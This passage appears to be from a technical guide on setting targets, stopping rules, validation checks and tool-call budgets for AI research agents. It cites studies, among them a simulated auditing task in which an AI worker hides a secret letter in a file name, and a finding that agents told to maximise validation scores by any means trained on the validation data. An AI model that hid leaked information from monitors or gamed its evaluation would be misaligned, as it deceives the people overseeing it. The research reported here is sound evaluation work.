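The simplest way to estimate f, the share of wrong labels, is an audit. An expert carefully relabels a random sample, and the share of labels corrected is the estimate. If 20 out of 400 labels are wrong, the estimate is 5%, with a plausible range of about 3% to 7%. With a Bayes error of 3%, that puts the best attainable accuracy between 90.4% and 94.2%, which is enough to rule out 95%. The sample has to be random, because auditing only suspicious labels would make the error rate look too high. An expert who sees the old label first may be too ready to agree with it.

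Disagreement between annotators is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Two annotators who each make independent mistakes on 5% of clear cases will disagree on 9.5% of them. They will also disagree on ambiguous cases, and they won't disagree when both make the same mistake. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) measured how close a classifier was to the limit on GoEmotions, a set of online comments labelled by emotion. For the same error, the result varied from 0.38 to 1.03 depending on the estimator. The only conclusion that passed the paper's checks was that at least about 33% of the error was irreducible. Much of the raw disagreement in similar tasks turned out to be annotation noise, so treating all of it as ambiguity makes a problem look harder than it is.

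If annotators can give probabilities, the Bayes error can be estimated without building a classifier. A soft label gives the probability that a case belongs to a category, such as 0.8, while an ordinary label says only whether it does. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) takes the smaller of c and 1 − c for each soft label c and averages the results, which applies the definition of the Bayes error to a sample. If the soft labels are exact, the estimate is within 2.1 percentage points of the truth at least 95% of the time with 1,000 cases, and within 0.7 points with 10,000.

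Exact soft labels are rare. People usually approximate them by asking several annotators and taking the share who chose the category, which makes the estimate of the lowest achievable error rate too low. A case that is truly 50–50 should contribute 0.5 to the average. But three annotators will all agree a quarter of the time, contributing 0, and otherwise split two to one, contributing 1/3, so the case contributes only 0.25 on average. The bias is much smaller for clearer cases. One with a true probability of 0.9 should contribute 0.1 and contributes 0.09 on average.

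Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved that this bias is always downward and shrinks quickly when most cases are clear. Their example was CIFAR-10H, 10,000 small photographs with about 50 labels each, grouped into animals and other things. The earlier theory allowed a bias of up to 0.557 for this set, which is too large to be useful for an error rate. The new bound is 0.00276, about a quarter of a percentage point.

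Soft labels can also make the estimated error limit too high. When Ishida and colleagues applied their method to CIFAR-10H, an image classifier called a Vision Transformer seemed to beat the limit in all four groupings they tried, which should be impossible. This happened because the original labels came from searches for full-size pictures, whereas the new annotators had seen only shrunken versions and were less sure of them. When the researchers scored the classifier against labels drawn from the new annotators, its error was level with the limit or slightly above it. The soft labels have to come from the same process as the labels used for the score. If a score is clearly better than the estimated limit, the estimate or the score is wrong.

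Ushio and colleagues offer a repair for distorted soft labels, provided that each case also has one ordinary label. Their method, isotonic calibration, has three steps:

1. Sort the cases by their soft labels, from lowest to highest.
2. Find the sequence of probabilities that never decreases and comes closest to the ordinary labels, by squared error.
3. Use these probabilities as the soft labels and average the smaller of c and 1 − c as before.

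If the original soft labels at least rank the cases correctly, the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of cases grows. Calibration alone isn't enough, where calibration means that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. For example, two equally common categories might be perfectly distinguishable while every case has a soft label of 0.5. Those labels are calibrated, since half the cases belong to each category, but they give a Bayes error of 50% when the true value is 0.

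Reviewers' scores can serve as soft labels too. Ishida and colleagues used them to estimate how predictable acceptance decisions were at ICLR, a machine learning conference, and got a Bayes error between 6.8% and 9.6% for each year from 2017 to 2023. A classifier with only those scores could not have been expected to reach 95% accuracy in any of those years.

### When there is only one label per case

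Most datasets have a single label per case and no soft labels. The usual approach is then to look at each case's nearest neighbour, the most similar other case. If a classifier simply copies the neighbour's label, it suffers from the noise in that label as well as the noise in the case's own, so its error is up to about twice the Bayes error. For two categories and a very large dataset, a classic result turns the copying error e into a lower bound:

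b ≥ e / (1 + √(1 − 2e)).

For example, if copying the neighbour's label is wrong 14.2% of the time, the bound is 7.7%. The calculation uses the labels as they are, so b includes the effect of wrong labels.

Renggli and colleagues built a tool called Snoopy based on this formula. The user supplies a dataset and a target accuracy. Snoopy converts the data into numbers in many ways, most of them using existing neural networks, calculates the bound for each version and keeps the lowest. It then reports whether the target is "realistic" or "unrealistic". The 95% target needed this check, which takes far less computation than training a full set of models.

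The tool's "unrealistic" verdict needs more caution than its "realistic" one, because two problems can make the estimated error too high. With too few cases, the nearest neighbour isn't very near, and its label may differ for reasons other than noise. The conversion into numbers can also lose information. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the overestimation directly, using simulated tasks with a known Bayes error. The ranges from nearest-neighbour methods often lay entirely above the true value, even with 4,000 samples, and the problem was worst when the true error was low. *Bayes Error Rate Estimation in Difficult Situations* (2025) also found that the accuracy of several estimators changed significantly with the type of problem and the number of input variables.

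A user can test an estimator on their own data by adding noise. If the estimated lowest achievable error is 7.7% and the user flips another 10% of the labels at random, the estimate should rise to about 0.10 + 0.077 × 0.8, or 16.2%. If it doesn't, the estimator is not reliable on this dataset. Ushio and colleagues used a version of this test to compare calibration methods on six real datasets, and isotonic calibration was among the best on most of them.

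### Noise, missing inputs and weak models

A disappointing score does not have to be the fault of noise. The inputs may lack a variable that affects the outcome, or the model may be too weak to use the inputs it has. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) makes a similar distinction between randomness in the outcome, errors of measurement and errors of learning, which can all look like a ceiling on accuracy. The remedies are different:

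| Cause | Typical evidence | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Repeated measurements or labels of the same case differ about as much as the model's predictions miss | Better or repeated measurements, corrected labels |
| Missing inputs | Repeats agree, but separate cases with the same recorded inputs have different outcomes | Recording the missing variable |
| Weak model | The error is well above the limit, follows a visible pattern or keeps falling with more data | A better model, more data or a longer search |

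An agent working on a fixed dataset can improve accuracy only by improving the model. More time won't remove noise from the data or supply missing inputs.

One of Dai and colleagues' simulated tasks shows how much a missing input can raise the Bayes error. An auditor has to decide whether an AI worker leaked a secret letter by hiding it in a file name. The Bayes error is 1.9% if the auditor knows the letter, 7.4% if the auditor knows only that it is one of about four, and 14.5% if it is one of about eight. The 7.4% is close to the 7.7% in the classifier example, where much of the error came from wrong labels. Here every label is correct, so a label audit would find nothing to fix, but revealing the letter would remove most of the error.

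The same tests show that a low Bayes error doesn't mean a model will get near it. In two of the three simulated settings, simple classifiers and a program-writing agent fell furthest short of the best attainable accuracy when the Bayes error was lowest. With only 50 training examples, they hadn't learned enough to use the information available. Calculating the best attainable accuracy can therefore rule out a target above it, but doesn't guarantee that an agent will reach a lower one.

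### Stopping at the noise level

Using the noise to decide when to stop is a much older idea than AI agents. It comes from inverse problems, in which people reconstruct something they can't observe from indirect and noisy measurements, such as an image of the body from a scan. The algorithms usually work step by step. Early steps recover the strong, stable features, and later ones begin to fit the noise, so the reconstruction can get worse even as it matches the measurements better.

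V. A. Morozov's discrepancy principle is to stop once the residual, the remaining mismatch with the data, is as small as the noise. The true answer would leave a residual of that size, so a smaller one is not evidence of a better answer. If an equation is fitted to 500 measurements with 1% noise, reducing its mean absolute percentage error to 0.1% by adding terms would take roughly 490 adjustable coefficients. That is almost one per measurement, so the equation would largely reproduce the data, including the noise.

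Celisse and Wahl (2020), in *Analyzing the discrepancy principle for kernelized spectral filter learning algorithms*, studied a statistical version of the rule for a family of methods that includes gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model to reduce its error. Training stops when the mean squared residual falls to σ² or when it reaches a maximum training time, which they call an "emergency stop". They point out that the maximum can be infinite for their methods because the residual always falls to zero eventually. An agent searching for an equation may never get the residual down to σ², so it needs a finite maximum.

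Their analysis also shows a weakness in setting the threshold exactly at the noise level. The residual varies by chance from sample to sample. When the function to be learned is smooth, the useful improvements are smaller than this variation, and the rule tends to stop too late. The threshold also causes trouble when the candidates are fixed equations. The true equation has a mean squared residual above σ² in about half of all samples, and in those samples an agent that had found it would keep searching.

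The usual remedy is a safety factor, which allows the residual to be somewhat larger than the noise. In *Minimax-Optimal Early Stopping for SGD via the Discrepancy Principle*, Jahn, Pillaud-Vivien and Schertzer (2026) worked out how large the factor should be for stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model using one randomly chosen data point at a time. They proved that, under certain conditions, the rule stops with an error within a constant factor of the best any method could guarantee. It also takes at most a constant factor more steps than a rule that knew the ideal stopping time in advance.

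The proof requires a known noise level and a safety factor above 1/(1 − ν), where ν grows with step size. Choosing data points at random keeps the residual slightly above the noise, so a run may never meet a threshold set right at the noise level. At the largest step size the proof covers, ν is 1/4, so the factor must exceed 1.33. In simulations that met these conditions, every run stopped. With a factor of 1.01 at the same step size, 98% of runs on one test problem used up their budget without stopping, although the rule still worked on two others. A threshold that is only slightly too strict can therefore keep a run going until its budget runs out, even if it would otherwise have stopped by itself.

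### A target for the equation example

The safety factor for an agent's target depends on how much the score varies by chance. With 1% noise, the true equation's absolute percentage error on a single point has a mean of 0.80% and a standard deviation of 0.60%. Over 500 points, its MAPE has a standard error of 0.60%/√500, or about 0.027%. The true equation would miss a target of 0.80% in nearly half of samples, but it meets a target of 0.85%, about two standard errors above the 0.80% limit, in about 97% of them.

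The target also lets some wrong equations through. The table shows how often an equation would pass if all its predictions were off by the same percentage:

| Error in the predictions | Expected MAPE | Chance of passing at 0.85% |
|---|---|---|
| None (the true equation) | 0.80% | about 97% |
| 0.2% | 0.81% | about 90% |
| 0.3% | 0.83% | about 70% |
| 0.4% | 0.86% | about 35% |
| 0.5% | 0.90% | about 6% |

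MAPE is poor at detecting small errors because noise hides them, so an equation that meets the MAPE target needs a second test. One option is to check whether the errors cancel out when averaged with their signs kept. If the predictions are all 0.3% too high, this average is 0.3%, while chance alone would produce only about 0.045% in either direction. Plotting the errors against each input can reveal subtler patterns, since the true equation leaves none.

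The user can also test for simplicity by preferring the equation with the fewest terms among those that pass, and accepting a longer one only if it fits clearly better. Adding a useless term with one adjustable coefficient to a fit of 500 points lowers the mean squared error by about 0.2% on average, so a gain of that size is no reason to keep the term. Simplicity is a sensible guide when the aim is to find a physical law, though a true law can be complicated.

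This assumes that the noise is 1%. If that figure comes from only 50 pairs of measurements, the limit is uncertain by about 0.08 percentage points, and the target has to rise to about 0.97% to accept the true equation as reliably as before. An equation that is off by 0.5% would then pass almost every time. When the target has to distinguish between similar equations, more repeated measurements may be a better use of money than a longer run.

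A classifier's target should usually be further from the limit than an equation search's, because a search can find exactly the right formula, but a trained classifier will rarely be as good as the best possible one. It makes more sense to start with the lowest useful accuracy and check it against the limit. The data in the classifier example allow 90%, but if the purpose requires 95%, the labels need correcting before an agent starts work.

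### When the noise level is unknown

When measurements cannot be repeated, the differences between neighbouring readings give a rough estimate of the noise, provided the readings are close together and the quantity changes smoothly. The estimate will be somewhat too high because it includes the real change from one reading to the next. A harness can estimate the noise automatically, as LegoSR's does.

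Without such an estimate, there is no general way to set the threshold. Jahn and colleagues note that if the noise can take the worst possible form, no stopping rule that doesn't use the noise level is guaranteed to approach the true answer. Some rules work without the noise level, but they rely on the noise being random.

The user can instead set a target relative to a baseline, such as halving the error of a straight-line fit. A pass then means a real improvement on a simple model, but the target may still be out of reach. If the straight line has an error of 1.2% and the noise is 1%, for example, halving the error is impossible. A modest relative target is more likely to be reachable, but the agent still needs another way to end the run.

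The user can also set no target and ask for the best equation of each length within a fixed budget. If the error falls from 12% to 3% to 0.82% as the equations get longer, then stays at 0.81% however many terms the agent adds, the noise is probably about 1%. The error could also level off because an input is missing or because the agent keeps overlooking the right term, so this noise estimate needs checking against repeated measurements where they are available. If it holds up, the user can use it to set the next run's target.

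## Telling a real pass from a lucky one

A classifier's true accuracy is the share it would get right of an unlimited supply of similar cases with labels from the same source. Its score on a validation set is only an estimate of this, and will be a little higher or lower by chance. A fixed target can therefore fail in two opposite ways, depending largely on the size of the validation set. On a small set, a classifier whose true accuracy is below the target will sometimes meet it by luck, which is a false pass. On a large set this almost never happens, so an agent whose target is above the best attainable score will keep working until something else stops it.

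### How often luck produces a pass

In the classifier example, the best attainable accuracy is 92.3% and the target is 95%. On 200 validation cases, a classifier with a true accuracy of 92.3% gets 184.6 right on average, with a standard deviation of 3.8. It needs 190 to pass, and by the binomial distribution it gets there 9.1% of the time. If p is the chance that one attempt passes by luck, the chance of at least one false pass in k independent attempts is

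1 − (1 − p)ᵏ,

which comes to 85% for 20 attempts.

| Validation cases | Correct answers needed | One attempt passes by luck | At least one of 20 independent attempts passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 21% | 99% |
| 200 | 190 | 9.1% | 85% |
| 500 | 475 | 1.1% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 0.04% | 0.9% |

With 100 or 200 cases, the agent may well report success before long, and the user gets a classifier that is worse than its score suggests. With 1,000 cases, the agent will in practice keep going. The equation example is an extreme case of this. On 500 points with 1% noise, a target of 0.1% is about 26 standard errors below the 0.80% expected from the true equation, so the agent will never reach the target by luck.

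The figures for 20 attempts are too high for most real runs, because the agent scores all its attempts on the same cases. If those cases are easy, every score goes up together. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the chance of a false pass in 20 attempts on 200 cases falls from 85% to about 50%, and with a correlation of 0.8 it falls to about 30%. At the accuracy limit the correlation is almost complete, since two classifiers that both reach the best attainable accuracy must agree on nearly every case, so 20 of them would have little more chance of a false pass than one. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers closely resemble each other, and that this helps a test set stay reliable through more repeated use.

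### Why the best score keeps rising

Suppose an agent makes repeated attempts without any real improvement, and the harness keeps the best score, which can rise but never fall. If the scores are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of 10 is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of 50 about 2.2, and the highest of 100 about 2.5. With a true accuracy of 92.3%, the standard deviation on 200 cases is 1.9 percentage points, so the best score would climb to about 95% after 10 attempts, 96% after 50, and 97% after 100. On 1,000 cases, the best of 100 would be a little over 94%. A chart of these best scores rises quickly and then levels off, as it often does when the progress is real.

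Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured it in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round the model wrote four new versions, and the loop adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of problems. They also scored the results on 600 problems that the loop never used. When the fixed set had 16 problems, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on the unused problems. With 256 problems, the difference was 1 to 5 points. After the first rewrite, only 4–39% of the new versions were real improvements, so the loop had many chances to adopt one that was not.

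*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) tested the same habit of keeping any change that raises the score, using 40 problems and small models. When no real gain was available, the loop still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72–100% of them were not improvements. PACE replaces this rule with a running test that gives each problem to both the old and the new version and ignores the problems that both get right or both get wrong. The harness starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 1.5 whenever only the new version is right, and halves it whenever only the old one is. It adopts the new version if the stake reaches 20. When the new version is no better, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20, however often the harness checks. A new version that is right in every disagreement is adopted after eight disagreements. *SAGE* (2026) also compares versions on the same items and requires statistical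 confidence, and it recommends a stricter test for noisier tasks.

It is less clear that stricter rules improve final results. In ZayxShawn's runs where no gain was available, the weakest model lost 4.9 points under the simple rule and stayed level under PACE. Hu and Tang saw a similar decline in exploratory runs but not in their preregistered study. None of the stricter rules they tested beat the simple one over whole runs. This may be because a version adopted partly by luck has an inflated score that later versions must beat, so the simple rule becomes stricter on its own.

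A lenient rule during the search does little harm if someone checks the winning version on fresh data. Hu and Tang found that scoring the first and the current version on 64 unused problems removed the average bias from the reported gain, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

### Checking a pass

A sound check of a passing score has five parts:

1. The agent searches on the validation set, and the harness records every score.
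2. When a score meets the target, the harness calculates a lower confidence bound and requires the bound to meet the target too.
3. The harness repeats the winning method with new random seeds.
4. It scores the result once on the held-out set.
5. It strictly limits any further use of the held-out set.

A 95% lower confidence bound is a cautious estimate of accuracy, calculated so that it exceeds the true accuracy in at most 5% of samples. On 200 cases, a classifier must get 196 right, or 98%, for its bound to reach 95%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 92.3% will do that about once in 2,200 attempts, while its plain score will reach 95% about once in 11.

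Good classifiers also often fail to meet the bound when the validation set is small. A classifier with a true accuracy of 97% would get at least 196 out of 200 cases right only 28% of the time. With 1,000 cases, the requirement falls from 98% to 96.2%, or 962 correct, and the same classifier would meet it about 94% of the time. Someone who needs to determine reliably whether a classifier meets a target should therefore put more of the data into validation, even though that leaves less for training.

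This protection covers only a single attempt. If the true accuracy is just under 95%, one attempt clears the bound on 200 cases about 2.6% of the time, and 20 independent attempts do so at least once 41% of the time. The usual correction is to divide the permitted 5% by the number of attempts, which raises the requirement to 198 out of 200. ZayxShawn objects that an open-ended run has no known number of attempts, but a run with a tool-call budget has a maximum. The correction also assumes that nobody used earlier scores to choose later attempts, which an agent does. The correction is a useful filter during the search, but it can't replace the held-out set.

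Repeating the method with new seeds tests for a different kind of luck. Training usually involves random choices, such as a network's starting weights, and the seed is the number that fixes them. Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, had an agent develop controllers for a simulated spacecraft and then audited its best results. In one task the spacecraft had to dock without entering a forbidden zone. The score was roughly the final distance from the dock in metres, with a penalty for violations, and the target was 0.7 or less. The agent's best run scored 0.33. Retrained with ten new seeds, the same network averaged 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.24, so an unlucky seed could easily miss the target. The researchers instead chose another candidate with a wider network, which averaged 0.38 with a standard deviation of 0.07.

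Jain and Linares's audit also requires a result to beat the baseline by at least twice the baseline's variation between seeds. The chosen network beat it by 5.2 standard deviations. But the baseline was so poor, at 8.45, that the erratic network would have passed this test almost as easily, and only the reruns showed a difference between the two. Jain and Linares ran the agent once per task, so their study doesn't show how much the search itself varies between runs.

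In the equation example, the agent can rerun its equation finder with new seeds and see whether it gets the same formula. But any luck in the validation data affects every rerun that uses them, so the agent still needs to check the formula on held-out data. If KeplerAgent's rule did use the error on the test data, as its paper describes, no held-out data would be left for that check.

A single test on the held-out set is easy to interpret because the agent has had no chance to adapt to that set. With 1,000 held-out cases, a classifier with a true accuracy of 92.3% has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of scoring at least 95%. If the classifier fails, its held-out score is still a fair estimate of its accuracy, unlike the best validation score.

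### Using the held-out set more than once

After a failed check, the user will often want the agent to continue. The agent then learns something about the held-out set from each score it receives, and the set gradually becomes another validation set.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, showed that reusing a holdout can make a useless classifier look accurate. They generated 20,000 cases with 10,000 random input variables and random labels, so no classifier could truly do better than 50%. They used half the cases for training and half as a holdout. From the variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves, they took the 500 strongest and combined them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both halves, but the margin above 50% was due entirely to chance.

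Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the holdout. For an agent, the harness would do this job, with the validation set in place of the training data:

1. The program compares the score on the analyst's own data with the score on the holdout.
2. If the two are close, it returns only the analyst's own score. "Close" means within a fixed tolerance, such as 4 percentage points, plus a little random noise.
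3. If they are not close, it returns the holdout score with random noise added, and takes one unit from an overfitting budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

An analyst who isn't overfitting learns almost nothing about the holdout, so the same data can be reused for a very large number of checks. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result. But by the bound in the proof, the formal guarantee would need roughly 4.5 million holdout cases for 20 checks accurate to within 5 points, with a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings with 10,000 cases in the experiment, and they say the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

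For an agent with a fixed target, a simpler method gives a useful guarantee with much less data. The harness answers only "pass" or "fail", and the run ends at the first pass. Before any check, the only answers the agent can have received from the held-out set are fails, so it has had nothing to adapt to. The chance of a false pass over the whole run is at most the number of checks times the chance of a false pass on a single check. With 1,000 cases and 20 checks, a classifier with 92.3% accuracy has at most a 0.9% chance of passing. Dwork and colleagues propose a more general version, SparseValidate, which answers yes-or-no questions and limits both the number of questions and the number of positive answers.

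Agents can also search with very little feedback. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told their agent only whether each new model beat the best so far. The harness allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements. With 5,000 validation cases, this setup guarantees with 95% confidence that the first accepted model's score is within about 2.4 points of its true accuracy, and the seventh's within about 4.7. On all eight datasets they tried, the agent did at least as well on held-out data as it did when it received full scores.

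### How much research agents overfit

The strongest evidence that agents choose lucky results comes from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past contests on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) let agents search for up to 24 hours and submit the solution with the best validation score. If the agents had instead submitted the solution with the best test score from the same search, the share of runs that won a medal would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. This is a large difference, given that the best agent won medals in 47.7% of runs. The researchers also tracked one agent's scores over time and found that its validation results kept improving while its test results levelled off and then fell slightly.

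A better method of choosing could not gain the full 9 to 13 points, because the highest of many test scores partly reflects luck in the test set, which no honest method can select for. Still, the loss seems to come mainly from the final choice, because the agents had usually found better solutions than the ones they submitted. When the researchers took the top three solutions by validation score and counted the one that scored best on the test, the agents gained about 10%.

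In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tried to close the gap with a stricter evaluation. Earlier agents split the data themselves and reported their own scores, so a lucky split or a bug could produce a high score that misled the rest of the search. AIRA2 divides the labelled data once, before the search. The agent trains on 80%. The harness scores every attempt on another 10%, whose labels the agent cannot see, and uses the last 10% only to choose the final submission.

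The researchers measured the agent's percentile rank among the human competitors. They credit the new evaluation with a gain of 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, though their table of averages implies slightly larger gains. Between 24 and 72 hours, the agent's rank rose from 71.8 to 76.0 with the new evaluation but did not improve without it, going from 56.8 to 56.3.

AIRA2 did almost as well when it chose its submission using the data that had guided the search as when it used the separate 10%. If the agent had overfit the search data, choosing on that data should have done clearly worse. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy and inconsistent evaluation caused most of the earlier decline, and that the agents had not memorized the data. They add that true overfitting may still appear with more computing power. Their comparison changed several things at once, so it doesn't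 show how much of the gain came from fixed splits and how much from hidden labels or outside scoring.

Bertran and colleagues give more reason for optimism. Their agent, which used a Claude Opus model, ran for up to several hundred iterations per dataset with full validation scores, and its held-out results stayed close to its validation results throughout. To find out why, they had another model compress each successful strategy into a prompt of at most 32 tokens, then gave the prompt to a new agent with access to the training data but not the validation set. The new agent came within 5% of the original's performance, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. A strategy that short can't carry much information about the quirks of a particular validation set. The paper also cites a study of over a hundred Kaggle contests that found little serious overfitting, even though competitors could see their scores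 on part of the test data.

The size of the validation set explains much of the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 cases for every classification task. At 92.3% accuracy, a score on 5,000 cases has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so even the best of 100 independent attempts would gain only about one point by luck. On the 16 problems in Hu and Tang's smallest setting, the standard error at the same accuracy would be nearly 7 points. Good results with large validation sets therefore give little assurance about an agent that has 200 cases.

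The agent's access to the validation data also matters. When Bertran and colleagues gave the same kind of agent those data and told it to maximize the validation score by any means, it often trained on them. The validation score was more than 10% better than the held-out score at 38 of 102 checkpoints. The short prompts also revealed this gap. A new agent given a 128-token description failed to reproduce the validation score at every one of those 38 checkpoints, and at only 6 of the other 64.

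## Choosing a tool-call budget

An agent whose target lies above the best attainable score needs a way to stop that doesn't depend on the score. The simplest is a cap that the harness enforces, such as a tool-call budget. The best size for the cap depends on how likely the target is to be reachable, how quickly successful runs reach it, and how much a success is worth.

### Why a cap always ends the run

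The success test ends a run only if the score reaches the threshold, and noise can keep that from ever happening. A budget of 30 tool calls prevents the agent from making a thirty-first, whatever its data look like.

This guarantee has two conditions. The harness has to count every step that can repeat, and each step has to end.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Agent on MSA Organization to Improve Protein-Protein Complex Structure Prediction*, used two limits to meet the first condition. Their agent prepares input for AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures, and uses the program's confidence in each prediction to improve the next input. The harness allows 60 completed AlphaFold runs per protein complex. That limit alone would not guarantee an end, because failed and invalid submissions don't count towards it, and the harness prompts the model to continue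 whenever it replies without taking an action. A second limit of 600 replies from the model guarantees an end because every reply counts towards it.

A cap on tool calls can't end a run if one of the calls never returns. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that look for formulas in scientific data, with at most 30 turns and one tool per turn. Its harness stops any program after 100 seconds. It also abandons any request to the model after 120 seconds and retries it once. These limits keep a run to about three hours at most.

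### What to count

Each unit of budget leaves something out:

| Unit | What it limits | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | The number of actions | Differences in size between calls, replies without a call, and paid requests from inside a program that the agent wrote |
| Turns | The number of replies from the model | Several calls in one reply |
| Tokens | What the model reads and writes | Fees for tools, and computing time outside the model |
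| Money | The total cost, if the harness has every price | Charges that reach the bill late |
| Time | Calls that hang and runs that drag on | Fast loops that spend a lot in minutes |

Tool calls are a natural main unit for the budget of an agent that fits equations, because each call is roughly one attempt. But one call might read a short file while another runs PySR to test many thousands of formulas. A tool that uses far more resources than the others needs its own limit, such as the limit of 60 AlphaFold runs.

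Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave each tool a separate budget. Their agents answered hard questions with two tools, one for searching the web and one for reading a page, and a run ended when either budget ran out. They preferred calls to tokens because calls determine how much outside information an agent can get, and because it is often impractical to predict how many tokens a task of many steps will need. They still measured the cost of each run in money afterwards:

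total cost = cost of tokens + Σ (calls to each tool × price per call).

A harness can keep the same total during the run, using the token counts returned with each reply. It makes sense to set the main budget in calls and add looser limits on money and time, in case a call is much larger or slower than expected.

### Why late calls cost more

A budget of 40 calls usually costs much more than twice as much as a budget of 20, because the model rereads a growing context before each reply. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 2,000n at the nth. Over n steps it reads

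2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n(n + 1) tokens.

The agent reads a total of 420,000 tokens over 20 steps and 1.64 million over 40. In the 40th step alone, it reads 80,000 tokens, forty times as many as in the first.

Model providers usually charge less for cached text, which is text the model has already read. In the table, ten cached tokens count as one full-price token, on the assumption that they cost a tenth of the normal price.

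| Steps | Input tokens read | Full-price equivalent with caching |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | 29,000 |
| 20 | 420,000 | 78,000 |
| 40 | 1,640,000 | 236,000 |
| 80 | 6,480,000 | 792,000 |

Caching makes a large difference, but doubling the budget from 20 to 40 still triples the cost of reading.

Counting each token only once can make an agent look cheaper than it is. *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (Dragic, Rio and Ifrah, 2026) describes an agent that answers questions about a factory by exploring a network of linked concepts and data tables. It read about 30% as many distinct tokens as a rival that started with the full 17,000-token description in its prompt. But the exploring agent resent its growing context to the model over 11 to 15 turns, while the rival averaged fewer than three. Which agent costs less depends on how much of the repeated text the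 provider discounts.

The harness can also keep the context short. Zhang, Bao and colleagues clear it after each round of work and carry forward only a summary, while the agent's files stay on disk. If a harness did this every ten steps and kept a 1,000-token summary of each earlier round, the agent would read about 500,000 tokens over 40 steps instead of 1.64 million. However, the agent might repeat work that a summary left out.

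### Deriving a cap from the odds

Suppose 30% of tasks are unreachable, each call solves a reachable task with probability 0.2, and a success is worth as much as 20 calls cost. Another call is then worth making only if its chance of success is at least 1 in 20, or 5%.

Each failure is evidence that the task is unreachable. A call fails 80% of the time on a reachable task and always on an unreachable one, so the calculation after each failure goes like this:

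1. Take the current odds that the task is reachable. At the start they are 70 to 30, or 2.33.
2. Multiply the odds by 0.8.
3. Turn the odds into a probability by dividing them by one plus themselves.
4. Multiply that probability by 0.2 to get the chance that the next call succeeds.
5. Stop if the result is below 5%.

After the first failure, for example, the odds that the task is reachable are 2.33 × 0.8 = 1.87, which is a probability of 1.87/2.87 = 65%. The next call then has a 13% chance of succeeding. The last column repeats the calculation for a set of tasks in which 60% are unreachable.

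| Failures so far | Odds that the task is reachable | Probability that it is reachable | Chance that the next call succeeds | The same chance if 60% are unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 70% | 14.0% | 8.0% |
| 1 | 1.87 | 65% | 13.0% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 1.49 | 60% | 12.0% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 1.19 | 54% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 0.96 | 49% | 9.8% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 43% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 0.61 | 38% | 7.6% | 3.0% |
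| 7 | 0.49 | 33% | 6.6% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.39 | 28% | 5.6% | 2.0% |
| 9 | 0.31 | 24% | 4.8% | 1.6% |

The ninth call, with a 5.6% chance of success, is still worth making, but the tenth is not, so the cap is nine. If 60% of tasks are unreachable, the cap is four. Looking one call ahead is enough because the chance only falls, so if the next call isn't worth making, no later call will be.

In general, if u is the share of unreachable tasks, s is the chance that a call solves a reachable one and V is the value of a success in calls, the cap is the smallest whole number n for which

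n ≥ ln[(1 − u)(sV − 1)/u] / −ln(1 − s).

If every task is reachable, the rule never stops before a success. Each new call has a 20% chance of success however many have failed, so with a prize worth 20 calls, its expected gain is worth 4 calls. Someone who leaves out the possibility that a target is unreachable will therefore always think it worthwhile to continue. But if just 1% of tasks are unreachable, the cap is 26 calls.

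The cap's rough size matters more than its exact value. The next table shows the average result for different caps, again with 30% of tasks unreachable. The net gain is 20 for each task solved, minus the number of calls made.

| Cap | Reachable tasks solved | Average calls per task | Average net gain per task, in calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 74% | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 9 | 87% | 5.7 | 6.4 |
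| 12 | 93% | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 99% | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| 40 | Nearly 100% | 15.5 | −1.5 |

The best cap is 9 calls, and any cap from 6 to 12 comes within half a call of the best result. A cap of 40 is worse than not starting at all, because every unreachable task uses all 40 calls. Even the best cap stops 13% of the reachable tasks too early, and these false aborts make up about a quarter of the runs that reach the cap.

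The share of unreachable tasks influences the cap most. For a single run, this share is the user's estimate of the probability that the target is unreachable, and knowing the best attainable score helps in making that estimate. In the equation example, 1% noise makes an error of 0.1% unreachable for certain, so the right number of calls is zero. With a target of 0.85%, the true equation would nearly always pass, and the remaining doubt is whether the agent's tools can find it.

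### When the odds change from call to call

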